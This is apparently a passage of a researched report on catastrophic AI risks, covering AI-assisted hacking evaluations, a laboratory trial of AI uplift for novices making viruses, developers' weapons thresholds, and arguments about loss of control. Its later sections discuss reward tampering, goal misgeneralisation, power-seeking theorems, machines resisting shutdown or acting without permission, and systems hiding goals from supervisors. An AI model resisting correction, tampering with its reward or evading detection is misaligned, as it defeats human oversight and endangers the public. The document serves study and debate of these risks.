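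Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and there was no security team to notice the intrusion. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The NCSC warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks, especially those that fall short of its basic standards.

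The lack of a security team may be the most important limitation of tests of AI hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model succeeded in all of the short tests of attacking networks and exploiting flaws, but in only 52% of the tests of avoiding detection. Its predecessor scored 51% on avoiding detection, so the models have improved little at staying hidden even though they have become much better at breaking in.

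Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with the "Critical" rating that OpenAI gives the hacking ability of its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI uses that rating if, for example, a model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had earlier said it could not rule this out for GPT-6 Astra, and AISI thinks its own results support the rating for both models. The evaluators probably differ over how strong a defence has to be before a target counts as hardened.

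### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues that AI will help attackers more than defenders for now. An attacker's agent either gets into a system or does not, and automated tools work well with such a clear signal of success. A defender's agent has no equivalent, since a quiet week might mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked. An attacker can also try again after a failed attempt, while a defender who installs a faulty patch or blocks the wrong connection may shut down the business. A person therefore has to approve each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down.

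In its annual review, published six weeks after Chismon's article, the NCSC says the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own the systems, so they can monitor them, change them and decide what counts as normal behaviour. They can also use AI to search their own networks before an attacker does. In one British government project, AI found hundreds of possible security problems in live systems. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month.

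These two positions are compatible. Chismon was describing the near future and accepts that defensive agents could become reliable with more research. The annual review warns that defenders will benefit only if they invest and use the technology with discipline. On both views, defenders' prospects depend on how quickly organisations act, and organisations have a poor record. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, complains that they have spent decades "doing tech on the cheap", for example by running old systems that no longer receive patches.

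The same problem makes another of the agency's findings less reassuring. The NCSC says that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks were new, that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and that the attackers' tools are noisy and easy to detect. This is good news for organisations with competent security teams. But the agency has recommended the same precautions for years, and many organisations survived without them because attackers lacked the time to probe every system. Agents that are cheap to run remove that protection. The finding also describes what criminals were using in November, and the Zero Energy result shows that the best models can already do more.

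Criminals will probably have similar abilities soon. AISI estimates that models anyone can download trail the leading ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to reach comparable hacking skill during 2027. A company can monitor and block users of its own service, but it cannot do this once criminals run a model on their own computers. Bengio also worries about the safeguards on commercial models, saying in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that AI's ability to help hackers has grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block such use.

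Attackers seem likely to gain more than defenders over the next year or two. Large companies and governments may then regain the advantage by finding and fixing flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them. Small organisations are worse off because they have few security staff, and attacks have recently become cheap enough to make robbing them worthwhile.

### From crime to catastrophe

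Scientists who count cyberattacks among the catastrophic risks worry about attacks on the systems that keep people alive, and about how much these systems depend on each other. Fraud and data theft would not kill a million people, even at many times their present scale.

Scenarios of cascading failure usually start with electricity. A long power cut stops water pumps, phone networks and card payments. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel, which is hard to order and deliver when phones and payments have failed. An attack on banks could start a similar chain of failures even if nothing is stolen. A bank that cannot trust its own records may have to stop payments, and its customers then cannot pay their staff or suppliers.

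Shared software could make many of these failures happen at once. In 2017 the WannaCry ransomware spread to about 150 countries within days and led English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments, although the attack did not specifically target them. A country can usually cope when power or hospitals fail in one region because engineers and doctors elsewhere can help, but it has much less spare capacity if every region fails together.

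Some of the early steps in this argument look realistic. The NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to break into a simulated industrial control system, the kind that runs physical machinery, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

The later steps are more doubtful. To kill a million people, an outage would have to cover a large population and last for weeks, and engineers can often work around a damaged computer system. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in 2015, staff restored it within hours by operating the equipment manually. The forecasting panel named cyberattacks among the most likely causes of a major AI disaster, but it set the threshold for such a disaster at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, far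 below a catastrophe.

Motive is another obstacle to a mass-casualty attack. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient but won't change what they want. Ransomware gangs want money, so they need victims who survive and can pay. A mass-casualty attack would more likely come from a government at war, from a group that wants destruction for its own sake, or from malicious software that spreads further than its makers intended. Governments also have to fear retaliation. Making attacks easier weakens these restraints somewhat, because more groups can try and there are more chances for an accident.

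Greed and fear of retaliation might not restrain an AI system that attacked computers for reasons of its own. It might not need exceptional skill either. The break-ins during testing in the summer of 2026 included one by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Martin reports that the models used basic methods in most of these break-ins.

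## Biological weapons

A contagious disease could kill a million people more directly than a cyberattack, which could do so only through a long chain of failures. Each person the disease infects can infect others with no further effort from the attacker. If every case leads to two more, one case produces more than a million new ones in the twentieth round of infection. Explosives and most chemical weapons harm only people near where they are used, so an attacker who wants more victims has to make and deliver more weapons. Many scientists rank biological weapons among the gravest forms of misuse because this difference could let a small group cause harm far out of proportion to its money and numbers.

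Defending against a biological attack is also slower than defending against a cyberattack. A software company can sometimes issue a patch within days. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast for a vaccine, and the pandemic's official death toll is more than seven million.

Real outbreaks rarely keep doubling, since people become immune or avoid each other. An attacker also can't control where a disease goes, which should deter governments and most groups with their own population to protect. It would not deter people who want to kill indiscriminately, but there have been few of them.

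AI could help such people in two ways. It could guide a novice through making a weapon that specialists already understand, so more people could attempt an attack. Or it could help trained scientists develop a new weapon. Fewer people could attempt this, but the weapon might be worse than anything governments have prepared for. The evidence about novices is much better.

### A trial in a real laboratory

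The largest public experiment on AI help for novices in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. They randomly chose 77 participants to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out the steps and choose the materials themselves. Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus. Assessors did not know who had used AI.

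The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so, and five without it.

| Share completing the core tasks | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The work was much harder for novices, with or without AI, than almost anyone had expected. But so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. A trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

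Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In one core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% compared with 62.5%. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

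Between the second week and the eighth, participants who had AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

How much the trial can show about later models depends on why the novices failed. Some failures came from the models' mistakes, such as often recommending the wrong materials in one task, and newer models probably make fewer of these. Other failures came from clumsy technique or from not knowing what to ask, and a model with more biological knowledge will not necessarily prevent those. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because people are getting better at using AI and because developers are building specialised biology tools on top of general models. The trial is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025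 did not turn novices into competent virologists, but only weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Why written tests look more alarming

AI models do very well when specialists give them written tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.58 on a set of difficult virology questions, many of them about images, while human experts averaged 0.221.

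AI also helps novices with this kind of test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices answered biology questions and completed programming tasks. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, and in some tests those with AI matched or beat experts. The exception was a long written exercise in virology, where people with AI scored 0.534 and people without it scored 0.582, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

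This experiment appeared in the same month as the laboratory trial. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both, calls them the most rigorous attempts so far to study the subject empirically. The two studies' results are compatible because they measured different things.

One difference is hands-on skill. Biologists learn through practice how to handle delicate samples and how to see when something has gone wrong. These skills are hard to convey in text, which may be why participants in the laboratory trial valued videos highly.

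Another difference is that an expert who writes a test question has already identified the problem and described it in the right technical terms. A novice at a laboratory bench may not know there is a problem, and often can't tell whether the AI's answer is wrong.

Someone who gets a programming task wrong can also try again within minutes, but a laboratory mistake may become apparent only after days of work. The laboratory trial was easier than reality because the researchers supplied the equipment and ingredients, simplified some tasks and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. A real group would have to obtain everything itself without attracting attention.

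### The developers' thresholds

AI companies have to decide which models are too dangerous to release without special protection. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, an existing type of weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

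A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, if it can replace the rare human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. A well-funded team with such a model could do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, CB-1, but not the higher one. Anthropic has not shown that a science graduate could build a weapon with it. The company finds it hard to say with confidence whether any model passes CB-1, so it assumes that its recent ones do and applies the corresponding protections. That is a reasonable response to a laboratory trial that found little benefit but could have missed a moderate one.

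The judgement about CB-2 depends heavily on experts' opinions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that only a few people in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given any model a 4. But the ratings are far from precise. Two chemists thought Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

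A second exercise was less reassuring. Five teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease. They scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell them from the other three, and the best team without specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Replacing specialists is close to what CB-2 describes, but five teams are too few to show much, and a plan is much easier to produce than a working result.

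Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2 because it produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and was overconfident in its plans. It also made mistakes that took considerable expertise to notice, including errors of a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others built on them. Opus 5.5 was no better in several of these respects.

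In November 2026 Anthropic reached the same verdict on its newest model, Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the decision but doubts the method. Scores rise a little with each model, and Anthropic judges whether they have risen enough without having said what score would cross the threshold. In the latest exercises, 27 of 32 participants thought they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, while the equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way round the models' weaknesses and cause a sudden jump in what they can do, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

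His doubt seems justified. OpenAI's models made such a jump in hacking on the Zero Energy test. A jump in biology could also come from better tools or a more skilful user, with no new model for Anthropic to test. Anthropic can also change the thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to the threshold for new weapons among the recent changes to its safety policy.

The thresholds matter only if the protections behind them work. Anthropic runs automatic filters, called *classifiers*, that block dangerous requests as they arrive. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is available to everyone and has strong biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

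Mistakes can leave gaps in this protection for months. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters did not cover these chats for 11 months, though this doesn't show that any contractor sought a weapon. As with hacking, filters also do nothing to stop misuse of downloadable models.

### Whether knowledge is the bottleneck

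Sceptics argue that practical difficulties, not a lack of knowledge, have stopped people from making biological weapons. Much of the relevant science is already public, but the work also takes laboratory skill, equipment, materials, and months of secrecy in which any mistake could ruin the project. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists in the early 1990s, yet its attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths. If the sceptics are right, a chatbot that answers questions better than a textbook would do little to help someone make a biological weapon.

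The laboratory trial is the best evidence for this view. Almost all the participants failed, even though they had AI models that did very well on biology tests. People who used AI more did not do better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

But the same trial gives some reason to doubt that hands-on skill is such a strong barrier. Specialists had expected one task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to do it. In a harder task, a major problem was choosing the right materials, which depends on knowledge rather than hands-on skill. AI may eventually help with practical skill too, for example by looking at photographs of an experiment and explaining what went wrong. The models could already examine images in 2025, but 40% of the people with AI never uploaded one.

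The sceptics' argument is weaker for trained scientists, who already have laboratory skill and often equipment. They may lack advice from a neighbouring field, the kind of help the biologists credited to Mythos 5.1.

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked users whose work could have supported biological weapons. It said that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of possible misuse of this kind (Zimmermann, 2026, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*). CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* identifies the blocked users as scientists.

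The one case with much public detail is ambiguous. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a user wanted help with a grant application for research that could lead to better vaccines but could also make a virus more dangerous. Other people review grant applications, so someone starting a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to apply for one. The case is better evidence that ordinary and dangerous research overlap than that anyone was building a weapon.

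Anthropic's assessment of its own models is more worrying. The company said publicly that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It said "we cannot make that same assurance" about today's models. Anthropic is about to sell shares, so it has some reason to make its products sound powerful, but it has little to gain from linking them to biological weapons.

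The sceptics are therefore probably right about novices who used the AI of 2025, but their argument gets weaker as users have more training and the models improve. Much of the remaining protection comes from the fact that few people want to cause a pandemic. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models, and with trained biologists as well as novices, would show how much protection the difficulty of the work still provides.

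## Why highly capable systems may be hard to control

Unlike an AI-assisted biological attack, loss of control could happen even if everyone involved means well. The theoretical argument, which is older than today's models, is roughly that developers cannot write down exactly what they want, so they train a system on something they can measure. The system may then learn a goal that differs from both what they want and what they measure. Staying switched on and gaining resources would help it achieve almost any goal, so a capable system may resist correction whatever its goal is. People may not notice in time, because they cannot check work they do not understand.

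In this argument, a system can have a goal without having feelings or consciousness. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in the sense that it picks moves likely to lead to it.

The early steps have decent experimental support, at least in simple systems. The later steps rest more on theory, and most of the disagreement is about them.

### Why a system may learn the wrong goal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares setting an AI system's goal to drafting a law. Legislators try to close every loophole, but people with enough at stake still find ways to obey the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. In Russell's best-known example, someone asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives tumours to every living person because that is the fastest way to test millions of possible drugs.

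Simple systems already do harmless versions of this. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) collects several examples, although its author, a philosopher, doubts the overall argument. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Others wanted a system to stack a red toy brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top. It learned to stand the red brick on its end instead.

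Reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, so a system can learn to exploit any gap between the score and what its designers intended. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. More capable systems should find more of these gaps because they search more thoroughly. At the extreme, a system could take over the mechanism that awards the score and give itself the maximum. Bengio and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, where this is possible, a system maximises its reward by tampering with the mechanism and then guarding against being switched off.

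That result applies to a system that tries to maximise its reward. A trained system may instead pursue something that correlated with reward during training. Alexander Turner, who led the best-known mathematical work on power-seeking AI, makes this point himself, according to *The Veto Variable* (2026).

It is only partly reassuring that an agent may learn to pursue something other than its score, because that goal may also be wrong. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, and the coin-seeking agent that went to the coin's old position is one example. Thorstad describes another agent that learned to open chests with keys but, in a place with plenty of keys, collected them and ignored the chests. A third agent learned to cut down trees where they were abundant, then destroyed the forest when researchers moved it somewhere new. A better scoring rule would not necessarily have helped, since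 the agents did well in training.

Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely but doubts that it will be severe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. He also points out that the examples come from very simple systems. Language models are trained on text about nearly every area of human life and usually understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far behind the best models, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

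This is a good answer to Russell's example as a literal prediction. It is weaker against the worry behind the example, because a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. Con artists, for example, understand what their victims want. The model's answer also shows only what it writes in a conversation, and it may behave differently as an agent. Some misalignment seems almost certain, but none of the examples comes close to showing a system that would sacrifice humanity for its goal.

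### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation would be useful to a machine with almost any objective, so even a dull goal could be dangerous. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if its makers gave it no survival instinct.

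The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012. He argued that some intermediate aims would raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many different situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. This claim is called *instrumental convergence*. The usual examples of such aims are surviving, acquiring resources and improving technology.

Yann LeCun is its most prominent critic. He shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and now runs a company developing a different kind of AI. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019), he argued that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate each other. He also thinks people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. In his view, people form hierarchies because some of them have this urge. The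 Decoder reports his observation that the cleverest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss.

LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring ambition, and his argument is a fair warning against picturing AI as a rival animal. But it doesn't rebut Omohundro's argument, in which a robot resists shutdown as a means to an end. A system could also acquire such drives from its training data. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that language models learn by imitating human writing and may pick up human drives, including self-preservation. Evolution would then have shaped the models indirectly, through the people who wrote the text.

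#### The power-seeking theorems

Turner and several colleagues tried to settle part of this dispute with mathematics. Suppose a system must end up permanently switched off, in room A or in room B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these outcomes, and being switched off gets the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, the system does best by avoiding shutdown. If there were 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in only one assignment in a hundred.

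Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general versions of this result. They define the power of a state as the average reward that a system could go on to collect from it, over many possible goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the highest total reward the system can get starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because the system is already there. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a system stuck in the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random number. A system that can choose between staying put and moving to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher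 of two random numbers.

The theorems compare actions that leave more options open with actions that leave fewer. The rewards in any reward function can be shuffled among the states. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is best in at least as many of these shuffles as the second. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. So most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

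The proofs need strong assumptions. The system must behave optimally in a world with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. The world must also have symmetries that make one set of options contain a copy of the other. "Most" means most shuffles, counted equally, but developers don't choose goals by shuffling. Turner and colleagues give a small example in which the move towards more power is best only a third of the time, because it is a detour. They state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

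Later work relaxed the first assumption. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, extends the theory from optimal systems to ones that learn. A related result covers a broad class of decision-makers that people can direct toward different goals. But as *The Veto Variable* acknowledges, researchers still don't know whether the most advanced trained systems represent being shut down as undesirable.

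#### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad objects to counting goals with a thought experiment. It replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the system can never leave, where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If that is a good guide to how AI will behave, developers could easily make a system harmless by giving it a Dreamland. But if a clever system would treat Dreamland as another way of being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the original result is much weaker evidence about what AI will do.

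Thorstad also doubts that a system could easily have had shuffled goals. He would much rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him prefer robbery, but it isn't just luck that he doesn't, because his upbringing gave him his values. Good (though imperfect) training might likewise make a system unlikely to end up with terrible values.

These objections seriously weaken the theorems as a forecast. They weaken the coffee argument less, because it doesn't rely on counting. It relies on the fact that a robot can't fetch coffee while it is switched off.

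Thorstad's other main point, which applies to both, is that even if power is useful for most goals, an agent won't necessarily pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money is useful for many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, argues that an agent that likes to keep its options open might prefer to leave people in charge of their own affairs, since disempowering them would give it fewer agents to interact with.

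In the bank example, Thorstad stays honest because he has other values that outweigh the money. An AI system would need similar values, strong enough to hold even when it could gain enormously by ignoring them. The disagreement is about whether training can reliably produce such values, which is the question from the previous step. Instrumental convergence isn't enough to make the argument by itself, because it makes a moderately wrong goal dangerous only if nothing else in the system restrains it.

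In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may not predict much, because it is often impossible to say which of two options brings more power without knowing the agent's goals. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. These are the systems that matter most for catastrophe, and nobody can safely test the claim on them.

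### Supervising a more capable system

Hinton doubts that people could easily spot and stop such resistance. In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he says the only good example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. The difference in intelligence there is small, and it still took a lot of evolution to make that control possible. In his Nobel *Banquet speech*, he said that "we have no idea whether we can stay in control" of digital beings more intelligent than ourselves. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton expects such beings soon.

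Part of Hinton's reasoning is about how digital systems learn. Developers can run thousands of identical copies of a model on different computers, let each study different data, and then combine what they have learned. The copies can share knowledge quickly because they have the same weights, while people who have each learned a different subject need years to teach one another even a few of them. Human supervisors can't combine their knowledge this way, so they could fall behind even if each copy learned no faster than a person.

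Hinton proposes giving AI something like a mother's concern for her child. He predicts that most such systems would not want to lose this instinct, "because they don't want us to die" (Fortune, 2025). His proposal amounts to saying that developers should give AI the right goal, and he has not explained how they could do it.

LeCun thinks people will stay in charge of AI. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), which discusses whether AI will make scientific discoveries by itself, he expects it to remain a tool for a long time, with scientists directing it much as a professor directs a doctoral student. AI systems may be better than people at solving individual problems, he says, but "we will still be their boss", just as good professors already supervise students who are cleverer than they are.

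People can supervise others who know more than they do because they can check the work and because the experts have reasons to cooperate. A president who directs physicists can ask another physicist for a second opinion, and physicists need salaries and can go to prison. A professor can usually follow a student's work if the student explains it. It is unclear which of these safeguards would still work if thousands of copies of the same AI model were both doing the work and giving the second opinion.

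LeCun is also confident because he thinks today's language models cannot plan properly or understand the physical world, and that human-level AI needs new ideas, though he has no doubt it will arrive eventually. His criticism may still hold for robots, but it is harder to defend for software now that OpenAI's models have solved the Zero Energy hacking test by themselves.

How well people could supervise highly capable systems depends on the task, because checking work is sometimes much easier than doing it. LeCun notes that developers can run a program or check a mathematical proof, so they can grade a system on these without knowing how to produce the answer. They have no such test for whether a company's ten-year strategy is wise, or whether a million lines of code contain a deliberately planted flaw. A supervisor has to judge such work by appearances, and training on those judgements rewards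 work that looks right. A system with a goal that its developers would dislike would also have a reason to hide it. Thorstad, despite his doubts, accepts that current systems are hard to interpret and that this could let misaligned goals go undetected.

### The off-switch game

The obvious safeguard is an off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason not to disable its off switch. Russell co-wrote the paper, and the game is the clearest small model of his proposed remedy.

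A machine aims to do what is best for the person in charge of it, but it isn't sure whether its plan is good for them. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or defer, which means telling the person about the plan and letting them either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the machine defers to a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the plan if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, so the machine does best by leaving the switch alone.

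Real people make mistakes. Suppose the person blocks a good plan with probability e and allows a bad one with the same probability. The first kind of mistake lowers the average value of deferring by 6e and the second by 8e, so deferring is now worth 6 − 14e. It remains the best choice until e reaches about 43%, and beyond that the machine should switch itself off. If the person decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth −1.

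The result changes if the machine is more confident:

| Machine's probability that the plan is good | Acting at once | Deferring | Error rate at which deferring stops being best | What the machine does then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | about 43% | Switches itself off |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | about 9.5% | Acts without permission |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | about 2% | Acts without permission |
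| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | any error at all | Acts without permission |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a machine whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

Δ = σ²s − |μ|c

where s measures how much more readily the person allows a plan as its value rises, and c is the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and the person's good sense. The second is what the machine would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. The machine leaves the switch alone when the first term is larger.

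A machine will accept being switched off, even without a special rule, if it aims to benefit a person, is unsure what that requires, and expects the person to know better. This answers the coffee argument, because a robot that is unsure whether anyone wants coffee can learn from a person reaching for the switch.

### The limits of uncertain machines

Russell proposes building machines that work this way in general. They would try to learn human preferences rather than pursue a fixed objective, and would treat each correction as evidence of what people want.

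The machine's uncertainty about what people want may not last, because it should become more confident as it learns about them. The table shows how quickly that confidence reduces its tolerance for human error. Meanwhile, people will probably make more errors as the machine's work becomes harder to understand. Both trends make the machine more likely to act without permission.

A machine would sometimes be right to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. If a machine is right 99% of the time and its supervisor only 90%, overruling the supervisor helps on average. But people want an off switch mainly for the times when a machine is confident and wrong, and in those cases it would calculate that it should ignore them.

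Designers could make the machine less confident than its evidence justifies. It would then defer more often but be less useful, and the loss of usefulness grows when it has more actions to choose from. A company in a competitive market would be tempted to set its confidence too high.

The game also simplifies a lot. It has one person, one machine and one decision, and the machine can learn what the person wants only from that person's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what the person wants from those sources and then decide for itself. The original game's assumptions about beliefs and human errors are typically unrealistic, so *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of both, but it still models only one decision.

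Russell's approach gives developers a better goal to design for, but its biggest assumption is that the machine already aims to benefit the person. Developers do not know how to guarantee that. A machine with the wrong goal would have no reason to treat a person's attempt to switch it off as useful information, so the coffee argument would apply to it again.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio proposes building AI without goals. His *Scientist AI* would estimate how likely statements are to be true without trying to influence what happens as a result, much as a weather model forecasts the weather without trying to change it. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest that it could help scientists with research, help to develop more advanced AI safely, and act as a guardrail that checks the actions an ordinary AI agent proposes. If an agent proposed installing a software update,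 for example, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms, and a separate program would block the update if the risk was too high.

The design of Scientist AI changes both the data and the training. An ordinary language model learns to imitate all kinds of writers, including people who are lying or trying to get their way. For Scientist AI, developers would label most text as a claim that somebody made. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The system would treat this as evidence that the company made the claim, and estimate separately whether the claim is true.

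Bengio would also train the predictor only on a fixed set of existing data, so that training doesn't reward it for influencing events. For example, a forecast that a candidate will lose an election could discourage the candidate's supporters and so come true. If developers rewarded the system for accuracy after the vote, they could be rewarding it for influencing the result.

The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues tries to show mathematically that this would work. A predictor could still be dangerous by accident, but to cause a serious disaster it would have to underestimate the harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible predictors would do this, and that training gives no direct push towards those few. Their main theorem is

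probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do equally well in training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. Those figures are only an illustration. The theorem is useful only if both numbers are small, and the case for that rests on plausible reasoning about how training behaves, which somebody would have to confirm in a real system.

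The guarantee is also limited to harm from hidden goals in the predictor. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or dangers that the data doesn't reveal. The paper specifies what labelling the data must achieve but doesn't provide a finished method for doing it. It also doesn't fully solve the problem of getting a system to reveal everything it knows, since a network might contain information that it can't put into words. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that the predictor might withhold knowledge but would not lie. A guardrail built on such a predictor could still fail to block a danger if the predictor didn't reveal what it knew about it.

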